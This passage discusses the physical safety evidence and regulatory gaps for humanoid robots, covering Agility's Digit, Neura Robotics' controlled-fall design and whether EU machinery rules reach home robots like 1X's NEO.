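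Earlier versions of Digit have worked more than 65,000 hours, according to Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde*. Agility also says that Digit 4 passed an independent evaluation against US workplace safety rules on a customer's production line. The deployed robots worked behind barriers, so those hours are good evidence about the machine's reliability but weak evidence about its safety when sharing a floor with people. General sales should begin by the end of 2027. If the standard for balancing robots takes until mid-2028, that would be at least several months before the standard is ready.

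The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to fall in a controlled way. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if the robot detects a fault such as a failed knee joint and can't recover its balance, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. It would then avoid hitting someone a metre away, though perhaps not someone right beside it.

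Agility expects robots to reach homes after factories, shops and hospitals, because homes need more advanced technology and more evidence, but other companies are already developing robots for them. It isn't clear whether the Machinery Regulation covers a wirelessly connected home humanoid, because it excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, and the humanoid might count as one. Where the regulation does apply to an autonomous mobile robot, the instructions must specify the areas in which it may travel and work. A family buying a home robot such as 1X's NEO would also need to know which tasks it can do without remote help, the dimmest light in which it reliably detects a child on the floor, and whether it may carry hot drinks.
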